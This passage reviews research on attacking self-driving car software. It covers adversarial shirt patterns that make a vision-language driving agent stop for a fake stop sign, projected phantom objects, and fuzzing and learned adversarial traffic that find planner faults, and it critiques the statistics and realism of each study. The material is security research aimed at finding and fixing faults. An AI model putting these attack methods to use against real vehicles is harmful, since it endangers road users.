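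Acero took 251 seconds per test and found 219 violations in 2,000 tests of openpilot, which works out to about 38 minutes per violation on a desktop computer. For Autoware, the figure is about six hours. An attacker who has the software therefore needs little computing time to find an attack in simulation. Carrying it out is harder, because the attacker has to find a car with the same software version and similar brakes and sensors, on a similar road, and bring both cars into the right starting positions.

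An attacker without a copy of the target system could try a transfer attack, using a manoeuvre developed against another system. Song and colleagues found no path that caused a crash in both openpilot and Autoware, but they tested the two systems against different rules, so this is only weak evidence that attacks don't transfer. The crashes had similar causes in both systems, so an attacker might learn from one system that blocking the view is effective and then improvise against another. The attacker could instead practise on real self-driving cars in traffic, which Song and colleagues consider unsafe and impractical.

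Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues give two reasons why self-driving cars might still attract such attacks more than human drivers do. A manoeuvre that works against one car should work against every car with the same software. The car's response is also predictable, so the attacker can be more confident of not being hit. Both reasons are weaker for a complete driving system than for a simple cruise controller, since about three-quarters of Acero's replayed attacks failed after small changes. Shared software also lets the defender correct a fault in every car with one update.

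Neither group tested human drivers as victims, so it is unclear how much more vulnerable the software is than a person in the same position. Celik and colleagues propose closed-track experiments in which human drivers carry out the attacks. These could show whether a person can perform the manoeuvres and whether the attacks would succeed against a real car with working emergency brakes.

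## A controlled experiment with pedestrians as attackers

The attackers in the automated searches each had a car. Pedestrians have fewer means of attack, and most studies include them only as possible victims. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) made them the attackers. In its simulation, people on the pavement wear shirts printed with a picture meant to make a self-driving car stop for a nonexistent stop sign. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' earlier survey of system-level attacks.

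A single pedestrian never stopped the car, and neither did two standing still. Two pedestrians moving along with the car stopped it in up to five of ten runs. The researchers conclude that a perception error changes how a car drives only if it lasts and several actors strengthen it together. The experiment varies the number of people, their movement and their clothes separately, so readers can check how much each mattered.

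### Why an error has to last

According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), many safety designs rely on filters, cross-checks or fallback behaviour to absorb perception mistakes, on the assumption that the mistakes pass quickly. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for a typical tracker of the time, running at 30 frames a second. The tracker accepted a new object after six consecutive detections (0.2 seconds) and dropped a known object only after 60 consecutive frames without a detection (two seconds). If an attack hides an object in 98% of frames, and the frames are independent, its chance of hiding the object throughout a given run of 60 frames is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

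A false object therefore has to last for much less time than a real object has to stay hidden. The attack can also be shorter than the error it causes. Jia and colleagues describe a method that redirects an existing track instead of erasing it. It had to fool the detector in only two or three frames on average, because the tracker then carried the error forward. They tested it on 20 recorded video clips, so no car acted on the result.

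Commercial systems have also reacted to very short errors. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed that a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, treated briefly projected images as real objects. According to Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, the image had to last about 400 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye. A person might hardly notice an image that short, but 400 milliseconds is 12 frames at 30 frames a second, twice as many as Jia and colleagues' tracker needed to accept an object.

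Stopping a car takes longer than making it react. When braking at a gentle 3.4 m/s², a car slows by about 5 km/h in 400 milliseconds and needs 1.6 seconds to stop from 20 km/h. If the false sign disappears halfway through, the car can speed up again.

This matters especially for SimLingo, the agent in the pedestrian experiment. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language model that receives one image from a front camera, the car's current speed and directions for the route. It predicts a path and a speed, and two controllers turn these into steering and acceleration. It has no tracker and receives no earlier images. The past therefore affects its next decision only through the car's speed and position, so an error has to recur until the car has stopped.

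Errors can recur even in a model without memory. OmniDrive, one of the three systems that Fernandez and colleagues tested, passes each image to its language model separately, but its unsafe answers still came in streaks nearly as long as those of the other two. The same mistake probably recurs because successive images of the same street look much alike.

An attack that fakes a movement may need an error that develops coherently from frame to frame as well as lasting long enough. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) argues that the error otherwise won't get through tracking and prediction and affect the plan. A false stop sign is easier in this respect because it only has to stay in place.

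An attacker can prolong an error by moving its source along with the victim. Chahe, Wang and colleagues, in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, had already put changing patterns on a screen carried by another moving vehicle. Sun and colleagues used a similar screen to lead a car to the wrong destination, and they list persistence over many decision cycles as a requirement of their attack. *Dynamic Deception* is new in using pedestrians as the carriers and having two of them share one picture.

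### The conditions and the two measures

The researchers ran the test at one junction in Town07, a ready-made CARLA map, after removing the junction's stop sign. In each run, SimLingo drove from a distant starting point to a destination beyond the junction. The pedestrians stayed off the roadway and either stood still or moved at about the car's speed.

The picture is a red flower whose colour and shape resemble a stop sign's. For the attack, the researchers digitally altered the flower so that a detector would detect a stop sign. A single pedestrian wore the altered flower, the plain flower or ordinary clothes. For pairs, the researchers split the picture across the two shirts and tested seven combinations: ordinary clothes, both halves of the altered flower, each half alone, and the same three arrangements of the plain flower.

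Each comparison tests a different explanation for why the car stops. If it also stops for people in ordinary clothes, their presence alone may be enough. If it stops as often for the plain flower, the computed alterations contribute nothing. The half-pictures show whether there has to be something on both shirts. With one or two people, standing or moving, there are 20 conditions and about 200 runs.

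The system-level measure was whether the car came to a complete stop before driving on. SimLingo generates a short comment at each step about what the car should do and why, and a stop counted only if the comment gave a stop sign as the reason, rather than a pedestrian or another object.

The researchers also used these comments for a separate, component-level measure. They divided the number of times the comments mentioned stop signs by the number of times they mentioned pedestrians. A high ratio was supposed to mean that the agent was mistaking the pedestrians for a sign.

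### Movement mattered, and so did the second person

This table gives the number of counted stops in ten runs. For the half-pictures, the two numbers are for the left half alone and the right half alone.

| Clothes | One person, standing | One person, moving | Two people, standing | Two people, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Altered flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
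| Half of the plain flower | – | – | 0 and 0 | 3 and 2 |
| Half of the altered flower | – | – | 0 and 0 | 3 and 2 |

The evidence for movement is good. In the 20 runs with two people and the whole altered flower, the car stopped five times, always when the pair was moving. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such an uneven split if movement made no difference. The chance that all five stops would fall among the ten runs with movement is

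C(10, 5) / C(20, 5) = 252 / 15,504 ≈ 0.016,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Counting the opposite split as well gives p ≈ 0.03. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues did not publish this p-value or any other for the stops, but the values follow from their counts.

Pooling the runs for all seven sets of clothes gives much stronger evidence that movement matters. The car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with a moving pair and in none of 70 with a standing pair (p ≈ 0.000001). But the repeated runs all used the same junction and agent, so they provide little evidence about whether movement would matter as much elsewhere.

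Adding a second person also made the attack more successful. In the three sets of clothes that both groups wore, a moving pair stopped the car in 9 of 30 runs and a moving individual in none of 30 (p ≈ 0.002). The researchers attribute this to size, since a shirt is much smaller than a road sign and two shirts can show a larger picture. As evidence, they report that a single pedestrian succeeded when they enlarged the figure until the flower was as big as a sign.

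Size is probably only part of the explanation. The car never stopped for a moving individual with the whole picture, but it stopped in 10 of 40 runs for a moving pair when only one of them wore a printed shirt. The researchers accept that the presence of pedestrians probably helped to stop the car by making the agent more cautious. A second person adds to that caution whatever they are wearing.

### The computed pattern may have added nothing

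The altered flower led to five stops in ten runs, and the plain one to three in ten. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would be common even if the two pictures worked equally well (p ≈ 0.65). Ordinary clothes led to only one stop, and the difference between that and the altered flower is more suggestive but still inconclusive (p ≈ 0.14). Including the half-pictures doesn't strengthen the evidence that the altered flower works better than the plain one, since the totals are then 10 stops in 30 runs and 8 in 30 (p ≈ 0.78).

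The alterations may still have helped. If the true stopping rates were 50% and 30%, an experiment would need roughly 100 runs with each picture to have a good chance of detecting the difference. But the stops don't show that a computed pattern is necessary to make the car stop.

The alterations worked on the detector they were designed for. In still images, that detector reported a stop sign in 32.57% of cases with the altered flower and 0.66% with the plain one. This advantage seems to have disappeared when the researchers transferred the pattern to SimLingo. Two moving pedestrians wearing the altered flower led to an average of 22.3 stop-sign comments per run, compared with 23.0 for the plain flower. The plain flower also scored slightly higher with a single pedestrian, whether standing or moving.

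The researchers did check that the altered flower could stop the car when mounted on a signpost in place of the normal stop-sign face. They do not report testing the plain flower this way, so the check doesn't show that the alterations were responsible either.

They note that the plain flower was effective, and suggest that someone with no technical knowledge could stop a car, perhaps by accident, by printing one on a T-shirt. The stops only weakly support this. The plain flower stopped the car three times and ordinary clothes once, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.58), and no one walking alone stopped it. The comments support a more modest claim, that a red flower makes this agent mention stop signs more often. Testing other plain pictures and a plain red shirt would show whether the colour, the shape or just any print has this effect.

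### What the comments do and do not measure

The average numbers of comments per run also complicate the researchers' explanation. Here both members of each pair wear the same kind of clothing.

| Pedestrians | Stop-sign comments | Pedestrian comments | Ratio | Stops in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0.4 | 15 | Not reported |
| Two standing, ordinary clothes | 21.8 | 17.1 | 1.27 | 0 |
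| Two standing, plain flower | 26.3 | 7.5 | 3.50 | 0 |
| Two standing, altered flower | 25.8 | 8.3 | 3.10 | 0 |
| Two moving, ordinary clothes | 13.0 | 4.6 | 2.82 | 1 |
| Two moving, plain flower | 23.0 | 0.9 | 25.55 | 3 |
| Two moving, altered flower | 22.3 | 1.6 | 13.93 | 5 |

The ratio is a poor measure of deception. With nobody at the junction it was 15, higher than the 13.93 for the most successful attack, because the agent had almost no pedestrians to mention. The number of stop-sign comments is easier to interpret, but it doesn't predict whether the car stops. Two people standing in ordinary clothes led to almost as many of these comments as the moving pair in the altered flower, yet the car never stopped for them.

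If the total number of errors decided the outcome, the standing pairs should have done at least as well as the moving ones. Persistence could still explain the result if the moving pairs caused longer streaks of errors, or caused errors earlier in the car's approach. The speed curves fit the idea of earlier errors, since the car slowed down before the junction when the pedestrians moved. But the researchers published only totals per run, and a total of 22 could be one unbroken streak or 22 separate errors. The runs also varied in length. Data on the length of each streak and the car's speed at each error would test this explanation directly.

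It is also unclear whether the agent failed to notice the moving pedestrians, as the researchers suggest. Renz and colleagues created SimLingo's example comments from a rule-based program that drove the car during data collection. When a comment gave a reason for the car's speed, it named only the one object the program was responding to. The agent may therefore have detected the pedestrians even when its comment mentioned only a stop sign.

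The comment may not state the real reason for the car's behaviour either. SimLingo generates the comment before predicting the path, so the comment can influence the driving, but Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from this step. On a benchmark of 220 short routes, SimLingo scored 85.07 with the comments and 84.41 without. This weakens the rule for counting stops, because a car might slow down for people near the kerb while its comment mentions a sign.

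Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues applied Fisher's test to the comments and found significant differences between one pedestrian and two in every condition. The test assumes independent observations, but comments from neighbouring frames of the same run are closely related. The differences also appeared when everyone wore ordinary clothes, so they can't all be due to the pictures.

The researchers reported no such test for the stops. The odds ratio, a measure of the size of a difference, becomes infinite when one group has no successes, and they take this as a very strong sign that the difference between one and two pedestrians is huge. But one stop in ten against none in ten also gives an infinite odds ratio, and a difference that small means very little.

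### An earlier clothing attack on Transfuser

In an earlier experiment, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (*Driving into Danger*, 2023) attacked Transfuser, a driving agent that uses cameras and lidar, in the same simulator. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, a pattern on one pedestrian's clothes was meant to make the car speed up and hit that person.

They object that the attack's success was inflated because the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road facing the car, which made the pattern appear unrealistically large, and did not move as the car approached. The objection about size is fair, and their own results with an enlarged figure support it. The setup is also unrealistic because few attackers would risk standing in front of a car that they were trying to make accelerate.

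The objection about standing still is less convincing, because the paper's own experiment found that movement helped the attacker. The two findings are compatible, since a person in the middle of the road stays in the camera's view without moving, whereas a person on the pavement soon leaves it. But then the difference comes from how long the pattern is in view, so standing still is not an unfair advantage in itself.

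Their failed attacks with a single pedestrian also can't refute the stop-sign study by Wang, Luo and colleagues, in which a single patterned T-shirt was enough to make a simulated car hit a pedestrian. The failed attacks used a different driving agent, a pedestrian at the roadside and a pattern meant to make the car stop. So system-level failure doesn't always require coordination. It doesn't always require a moving pattern either, since all three agents that Wong and colleagues tested stood still in front of fixed patterns.

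The Transfuser result may not apply to newer agents, because Transfuser drives poorly on a harder benchmark even without an attacker. Renz and colleagues report that its driving score fell from 66.32 to 0.58 when it moved, without retraining, from the first version of the CARLA Leaderboard to the much harder second version.

### How realistic the attack was

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues considered 27 agents and chose SimLingo because it was the only one that stopped at stop signs and drove on when there was none. The choice was reasonable, since a fake sign is unlikely to stop a car that ignores real ones. They suggest that the other agents had learned to give stop signs low priority because the CARLA Leaderboard penalises running one only lightly. The Leaderboard multiplies the driving score by 0.8 for running a stop sign and by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. The result therefore applies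 to one agent that followed stop signs unusually well. A production car might follow them even more reliably, or might check the sign against a map.

The junction may have favoured the attacker. Renz and colleagues trained SimLingo on a set of CARLA towns that included Town07. If the training routes passed this junction, the agent may have learned to expect a stop sign there. That would help explain why it mentioned stop signs six times per run when no sign or pedestrians were present. The researchers attribute those comments to general caution near junctions, which is also possible. They describe Town07 as a previously unseen environment, but that is true only in the sense that the pattern had not been used there before. A better test would use a junction that never had a stop sign, in a town on which SimLingo had not trained.

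The pedestrians also had an advantage over real attackers because a program read the car's exact speed from the simulator and adjusted theirs to match. People would have to judge the speed by eye and coordinate with each other, and they would react with a delay. A brisk walk is about 6 km/h, so even a car at 20 km/h would soon leave them behind unless they ran. The researchers acknowledge that the attack needs a road where the car drives slowly.

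CARLA's pedestrians are also a poor substitute for real ones in general. In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2026) call the lack of realistic and varied human behaviour a critical limitation of current driving simulations, and transfer recorded human movements into CARLA to address it. In the shirt experiment, the picture was part of the simulated pedestrian's surface texture. Real cloth hangs loosely and creases as its wearer walks, which could break up a picture that two people have to complete together.

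*Dynamic Deception* presents the attack as stealthy because the altered picture looks like a flower and the pair can end the attack by separating. But the researchers did not survey anyone about it, whereas Ma and colleagues did for their false road signs. A passer-by might see nothing odd about a flower on a T-shirt but still notice two people, each wearing half a flower, hurrying to keep level with a car.

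The harm in these runs was also small. The car stopped at a junction where it would normally have had to stop, then drove on. The same error on a faster road could cause a rear-end collision, but the pedestrians could not keep up with the car there. Someone who only wants to delay a self-driving car can step in front of it without a printed shirt or a partner.

No replication or published reply seems to have appeared since February 2026. The researchers have released their code and data, so another group could repeat the experiment at other junctions and with many more runs. They leave other signs, weather and lighting to future work, as well as why so many of the agent's errors never stopped the car.

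## Generated traffic and the question of who caused the crash

In the shirt experiment, the researchers designed all 20 conditions by hand. Many other groups use a program, which can produce hundreds of dangerous scenarios in a day. They usually call the result "adversarial" traffic, meaning that the program chose it because it was bad for the ego vehicle. But a person might not be able or willing to drive that way on purpose, and a better driver might not have avoided the crash.

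### Mutating scenarios

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and watching for failures. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies it to complete driving systems in CARLA. It starts with a route with no traffic and good weather. In each round, it adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or an invisible slippery patch, then makes several versions of the scenario by changing the new element or the weather, and runs them all. A run counts as a failure if the ego vehicle hits something, breaks a traffic rule or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. If no version fails, it keeps the one in which the ego vehicle drove worst and adds something else to it.

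"Worst" means the lowest driving-quality score, which is

score = −(*A* + *B* + *T* + *O* + *U* + *c*/*d*_min).

The first five terms count the moments of hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turning, oversteer and understeer. The last term grows as the ego vehicle gets closer to another actor. In that term, *d*_min is the smallest distance in the run and *c* is a constant. AV-Fuzzer's score measured only how much room the ego vehicle had left to stop. The DriveFuzz score also falls when the car skids on an empty road, so the search can find faults that involve no other vehicle.

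Kim and colleagues tested Autoware and Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA. They found 17 new faults in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in the simulator, and the developers had confirmed ten by the time of publication. One of the Autoware faults shows why they tested the whole system. The perception software measured distances from the centre of the car, and the planner also treated the car as a point. Neither error mattered much on a straight road, but in a turn the corner of the bumper hit an obstacle that the software had detected correctly.

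In six-hour tests of Autoware, the program found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without it. But the 19 failures all came from the same three faults, so this comparison doesn't show that the score helps find more kinds of fault. In two of the three, Autoware didn't try to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind. Kim and colleagues class this as a missing feature, since the sensors had detected the vehicle. Evasive steering might save lives, but few people would blame a human driver for being hit from behind.

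Unlike most work of this kind, the study includes a threat model. The attacker controls only things outside the car, such as a nearby vehicle, and can't touch the software or falsify sensor data. The researchers also capped the speed of other vehicles at 20 mph and of pedestrians at 6 mph, partly to avoid crashes that the self-driving car wasn't to blame for. They judge that an attacker could readily exploit 28 of the 30 faults in the driving software. They based this on simulation and on reading the code, and no human attacker tried to exploit any of the faults. To exploit some of them, an attacker would have to lure the car to a particular kind of place, such as the foot of a very steep hill.

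### Altering recorded traffic

A program can also start from recorded traffic. *AdvSim*, by Wang, Pun and colleagues, takes six-second stretches of recordings from several North American cities and changes the path of one vehicle near the ego vehicle. A car must be physically able to follow the new path. The program then recalculates the lidar data, including what the moved vehicle now blocks from view, and passes the data to the driving software.

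The search maximises a penalty on the path that the software plans. The penalty can cover collisions, distance from the path that the human driver took in the recording, and lane violations or harsh movements. Bayesian optimisation, which D4 also used, chooses each new change over about 75 trials per scenario. The researchers tested four lidar-based research planners and counted how often the planned path led to a collision within five seconds.

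| Planner | Recorded traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The average rises from 13.9% to 32.8%. That is an increase of 136%, less than the "over 200%" given in the paper.

These rates come from an open-loop test and are probably much too high for a moving car. Each planner received one second of lidar data and produced a single five-second plan, which the researchers played out without revision. A real car would replan many times in those five seconds, so it could brake once the other vehicle started to move across. Even with unaltered traffic, the planners "crashed" in up to a fifth of the situations (first column), which shows how severe the measure is.

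AdvSim guards against impossible situations by rejecting any new path that would hit another actor or cross the path the human driver originally took. Every altered scenario therefore has at least one safe way through. But the human driver took that path when the other vehicle was behaving differently. A careful driver who saw the altered vehicle coming might reasonably have reacted differently and crashed.

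Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scenarios transfer from one planner to another. NMP collided in 24.2% of the scenarios computed against P3, and PLT in 22.2%, well above their rates in unaltered traffic. Some of this transfer may come from shared design, because PLT used the same underlying network as P3. Training P3 on the altered scenarios reduced its collision rate in altered traffic from 32.0% to 17.7%, and slightly reduced its rate in ordinary traffic.

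### Opponents that learn

The altered vehicle in AdvSim follows a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does. Reinforcement learning can produce an opponent that reacts. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour those that bring higher rewards. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained such an opponent, called ExamPPO, whose aggressiveness the tester can adjust.

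The opponent receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, along with the dial setting α, which runs from 0 to π/2. At each step it speeds up, slows down or holds its speed. Its reward is

*r* = sin α × *r*_adv + cos α × *r*_eff + penalties + collision term.

The first part, *r*_adv, is high when the opponent gets in the ego vehicle's way and slows it down. The second, *r*_eff, is high when the opponent makes normal progress. At α = 0 the sine is zero and only progress counts, and at α = π/2 only interference does.

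Guo and colleagues tested three simple driving programs in highway-env, a lightweight simulator that works with positions and speeds instead of camera images. At a junction without signals, the share of runs ending in a collision varied with the dial as follows.

| Ego vehicle's driving program | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
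| Learned, without memory | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| Learned, with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |

The control looks more like a switch than the continuous, fine-grained adjustment Guo and colleagues describe. The likely reason is that the collision term takes a point from the opponent for a crash at the two lowest levels and gives it a point at the upper three. By level 4 nearly every run ends in a crash, so the top levels are little help in comparing driving programs. The effect also depends on the road. Where the ego vehicle had to deal with merging traffic, the collision rate never exceeded 18%.

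Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the exact figures, because it reported collisions in 96% of runs instead of 44%. Both experiments used the same junction and level 3, and apparently the same learned driving program, the one without memory. The paper does not explain the difference.

Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning for a different purpose in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Nature, 2023), to estimate how often a self-driving car would crash in ordinary traffic. Crashes are so rare that a tester would have to simulate enormous distances to see enough of them, and background vehicles learn little about provoking them from data in which almost nothing happens. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and trained the background vehicles on the critical ones, so that the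 vehicles learned when a hostile manoeuvre would be most informative.

The method corrects for the extra danger it creates. If a manoeuvre has probability *p* in ordinary traffic and the test uses it with probability *q*, a crash that follows it counts as only *p*/*q* of a crash. The estimated crash rate over *n* runs is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*/*q* over all runs that crashed.

Suppose drivers make a certain cut-in once in 10,000 encounters, and the test includes it in one of every ten. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. The researchers tested a real self-driving car on a highway track and an urban track, with simulated traffic around it. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

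This is the most careful treatment of generated traffic as evidence about safety, because it includes how likely each danger is. But weighting crashes by their likelihood in ordinary traffic makes the final rate useless as a measure of security, because a hostile driver can choose a manoeuvre that is rare in ordinary traffic. For a security test, the individual crashes the search found are more informative than the weighted rate.

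### Language models that propose the danger

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, presents ScenGE, a system that starts with a sentence describing a harmless scene, such as a car driving round a corner. ScenGE gives this sentence to a language model, along with relevant traffic rules, questions from driving-licence tests and descriptions of common pre-crash situations. The model proposes one hostile actor, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck, and writes the scene as code that CARLA can run.

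A second stage makes the encounter more dangerous. ScenGE picks the four of ten background vehicles whose movements matter most to the encounter and changes parts of their paths. Three terms guide the changes. One moves these vehicles closer to the ego vehicle, which leaves it less room to escape. Another moves them into its line of sight to the hostile actor, and the third keeps their movements smooth. The paper's formula maximises the total, but the text describes terms that should be small, so the signs can't all be right as printed.

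The main tests used three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning, with 800 scenarios for each generation method. The agents collided in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios on average. The paper's headline gain of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points between this figure and the average for five rival methods. The best rival, ChatScene, reached 75.1%, about seven points lower than ScenGE.

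Much of the 82% is due to the weakness of the agents. Liu and colleagues also tested LMDrive, which uses a large vision-language model and sensor data. Its driving score fell only from 87.7 without a hostile actor to 83.7 with one, and to 80.4 when the background traffic was altered as well. The last two scores each varied by about five points between runs, so it isn't clear that altering the traffic made LMDrive drive any worse.

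The researchers also tested an unnamed self-driving vehicle on a closed road, running two scenarios 15 times each. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from a hidden position in 73.3% of runs, and failed to change its path for an accelerating scooter in 60%. They had limited the vehicle's speed, which should have made both tests easier. They do not report how a human driver would have done, so the failures are hard to judge. In a separate survey, 30 licensed drivers watched videos of the simulated scenarios and rated them highly plausible and highly dangerous, but the researchers did not ask them whether they could have avoided the crash.

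### Why dangerous traffic is not an attacker

An attacker wants something, has limited time and knowledge, and usually prefers not to be hurt or caught. Most generators have none of these constraints, although Acero limited what its attacking car could do. ExamPPO's opponent earns a point for crashing its own car. AdvSim can try about 75 versions of the same six seconds and keep the worst. In ScenGE's full scenarios, the drivers of four other vehicles in effect help the hostile pedestrian by closing the gaps and blocking the view. Such coordination is possible, but it is a poor basis for estimating the risk from a single hostile person.

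The lack of an explicit attacker can also make a test too mild. AdvSim discards any path that hits another vehicle, although some attackers would accept a collision. DriveFuzz's speed limit of 20 mph rules out most of what a hostile driver could do on a main road. A generator that stays close to normal driving may never produce odd but easy maneuvers, such as stopping for no reason where nobody stops.

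The more common problem is that the developer learns nothing from the crash. *ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which a program generated 1,109 crashes in 240 hours. People who examined the crashes found that the other vehicles had caused every one. A developer has to search such a list for a software fault that may not be there, and an attacker learns little from it either.

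### Sorting crashes by fault

The main reply to this objection is fault attribution, which means deciding whether the ego vehicle or another road user caused each crash, and keeping only the crashes the ego vehicle caused. Lu and colleagues built this into AdvFuzz, which they later renamed DynNPC. ("NPC" is a video-game term for a character that no player controls.) The other cars choose manoeuvres during the run based on the ego vehicle's position, so they can get in its way without following a fixed script. A genetic algorithm chooses their starting positions and the weather.

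After a collision, AdvFuzz applies two rules from a model US traffic code. In a rear-end collision, the driver behind is at fault. In a collision during a lane change, the driver changing lanes is at fault. AdvFuzz discards crashes in which the other car is at fault under these rules.

In 12 hours on a simulated two-lane road, AdvFuzz found 540 violations while testing Baidu's Apollo 8.0 and attributed 470 of them, or 87.04%, to the ego vehicle. AV-Fuzzer found 260 in the same time, of which only 37 were attributed to the ego vehicle. But the automatic rules assigned fault for AdvFuzz's crashes, whereas two of the researchers examined the rival programs' crashes by hand.

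The 87.04% also includes violations other than crashes, in which Apollo crossed a forbidden line or failed to reach its destination. AdvFuzz attributed all of these to the ego vehicle without applying the fault rules. In one case, Apollo started to overtake a slow car, hesitated halfway between two lanes and got stuck, which is a real weakness but not the same as causing a collision.

The current version, DynNPC, corrects some of this. The researchers judged the results of all the methods with two separate diagnosis programs and manual checks. On average over five 12-hour runs, the ego vehicle caused 80.65% of the violations DynNPC found on a straight road and 82.12% of those at a crossroads. The best rival on the straight road, BehAVExplor, reached 74.46%, so DynNPC's lead in this share is much smaller than the first version suggested. DynNPC did find about twice as many violations caused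 by the ego vehicle, 153 per run against 76.

The share depends heavily on a DynNPC setting that fixes how much distance the other cars must keep before they may change lane, speed up or slow down near the ego vehicle.

| Required distance | Violations per run | Caused by the ego vehicle | Caused by others | Ego vehicle's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 404.8 | 141.9 | 262.9 | 35.05% |
| 30 m | 137.6 | 111.6 | 26.0 | 81.10% |
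| 40 m | 82.8 | 78.6 | 4.2 | 94.93% |

These figures are averages over the straight road and the crossroads. For 30 m, Lu and colleagues report 116.6 violations caused by the ego vehicle, but their results for the two roads average 111.6, so the table uses 111.6.

Apollo was the same in every row, so a tester can raise the share of violations caused by Apollo from 35% to 95% just by making the other cars more polite. The share measures how well the generator avoids pointless crashes, not how safe Apollo is. A security tester might prefer the first row, which has the lowest share but the most violations caused by Apollo. The other cars' driving style has a similar effect. When all of them drove aggressively on the straight road, the share fell to 68.57%, but the number of violations caused by Apollo nearly doubled, to 291.

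DynNPC found 20 distinct patterns of failure in Apollo 8.0, 12 of them collisions. Several of the collisions at the crossroads happened because Apollo's prediction software marked a slowly turning car as one it could ignore, and the ego vehicle then drove into the car's side. The researchers tested only this version of Apollo, so the results don't show whether later versions have the same fault.

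Fault rules can also favour the attacker. In ExamPPO's junction test, the opponent turns left across the ego vehicle's path. Guo and colleagues give the opponent the right of way if it enters the junction first, and count it as a decision failure if the ego vehicle doesn't yield. In most countries that drive on the right, a driver turning left has to give way to oncoming traffic. Under the researchers' rule, a hostile driver can gain the right of way by entering the junction first. It is still reasonable to expect the ego vehicle to brake, but whether it could have avoided the crash is a separate question from who had the legal right of way.

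### Measuring the car against a careful driver

Another approach is to check whether a good driver in the ego vehicle's place would have avoided the collision. CARS, a method from 2026, does this with the "careful and competent" driver models in regulation. The best known is in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. When a car in the next lane has drifted noticeably towards the ego vehicle's lane, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

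Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and a car in the next lane at 20 mph (8.9 m/s). The second car moves into the ego vehicle's lane ahead of it and holds its speed, so the gap closes at 4.5 m/s. The gap shrinks by 5.2 m before the model driver starts to brake, by another 2.2 m while the braking builds up, and by 0.3 m under full braking, at which point the two cars are travelling at the same speed. The driver therefore avoids the crash if the gap was more than about 7.7 m when the second car's drift became noticeable.

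If the ego vehicle never brakes, it hits the other car at the same speed whether the gap was 10 m or 6 m, so the wreckage would look much the same. Who is judged to have caused the crash depends on the rule. The table assumes that the lane change takes either three seconds (unhurried) or one second (very abrupt).

| Rule | Gap of 10 m (impact after 2.2 s) | Gap of 6 m (impact after 1.3 s) |
|---|---|---|
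| Every collision is a failure, as in DriveFuzz | System failure | System failure |
| AdvFuzz's fault rules, three-second lane change | Other driver's fault | Other driver's fault |
| AdvFuzz's fault rules, one-second lane change | Ego vehicle's fault | Ego vehicle's fault |
| Careful-driver model | System failure | Unavoidable |

If the aim is to find crashes that better software would have prevented, the fault rules give the wrong answer in two of the four cases. In an unhurried cut-in at 10 m, the ego vehicle has time to brake and doesn't, but it is not at fault under the rules because the other car is still changing lanes at impact. In an abrupt cut-in at 6 m, the ego vehicle can't avoid the crash, but it is at fault because the other car has already finished changing lanes. DynNPC reduces the second error by making the other cars keep their distance, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge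 that some of its lane changes still leave too little time to brake.

DriveFuzz found a real fault of this kind in Autoware. A vehicle cut in, and the planner ignored it even though the lidar and the perception software had both detected it. According to Kim and colleagues, exploiting the fault requires the other vehicle to end up within a metre of the front bumper. At a closing speed of 4.5 m/s, the vehicles would then collide within 0.22 seconds. A human driver would probably have crashed too, unless the earlier sideways movement gave enough warning, but ignoring a detected vehicle is still a planner fault. Filtering crashes by avoidability would discard this one and the evidence of the fault with it, so developers should still check how the software behaved in the crashes that a filter rejects.

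The careful-driver standard has its own weaknesses. The regulation's guidance includes a second model, which begins to brake gently before the situation becomes urgent, and the two models can give different results for the same cut-in. Human limits may also be too lenient a standard for a machine that can watch every direction at once and doesn't need a second to react.

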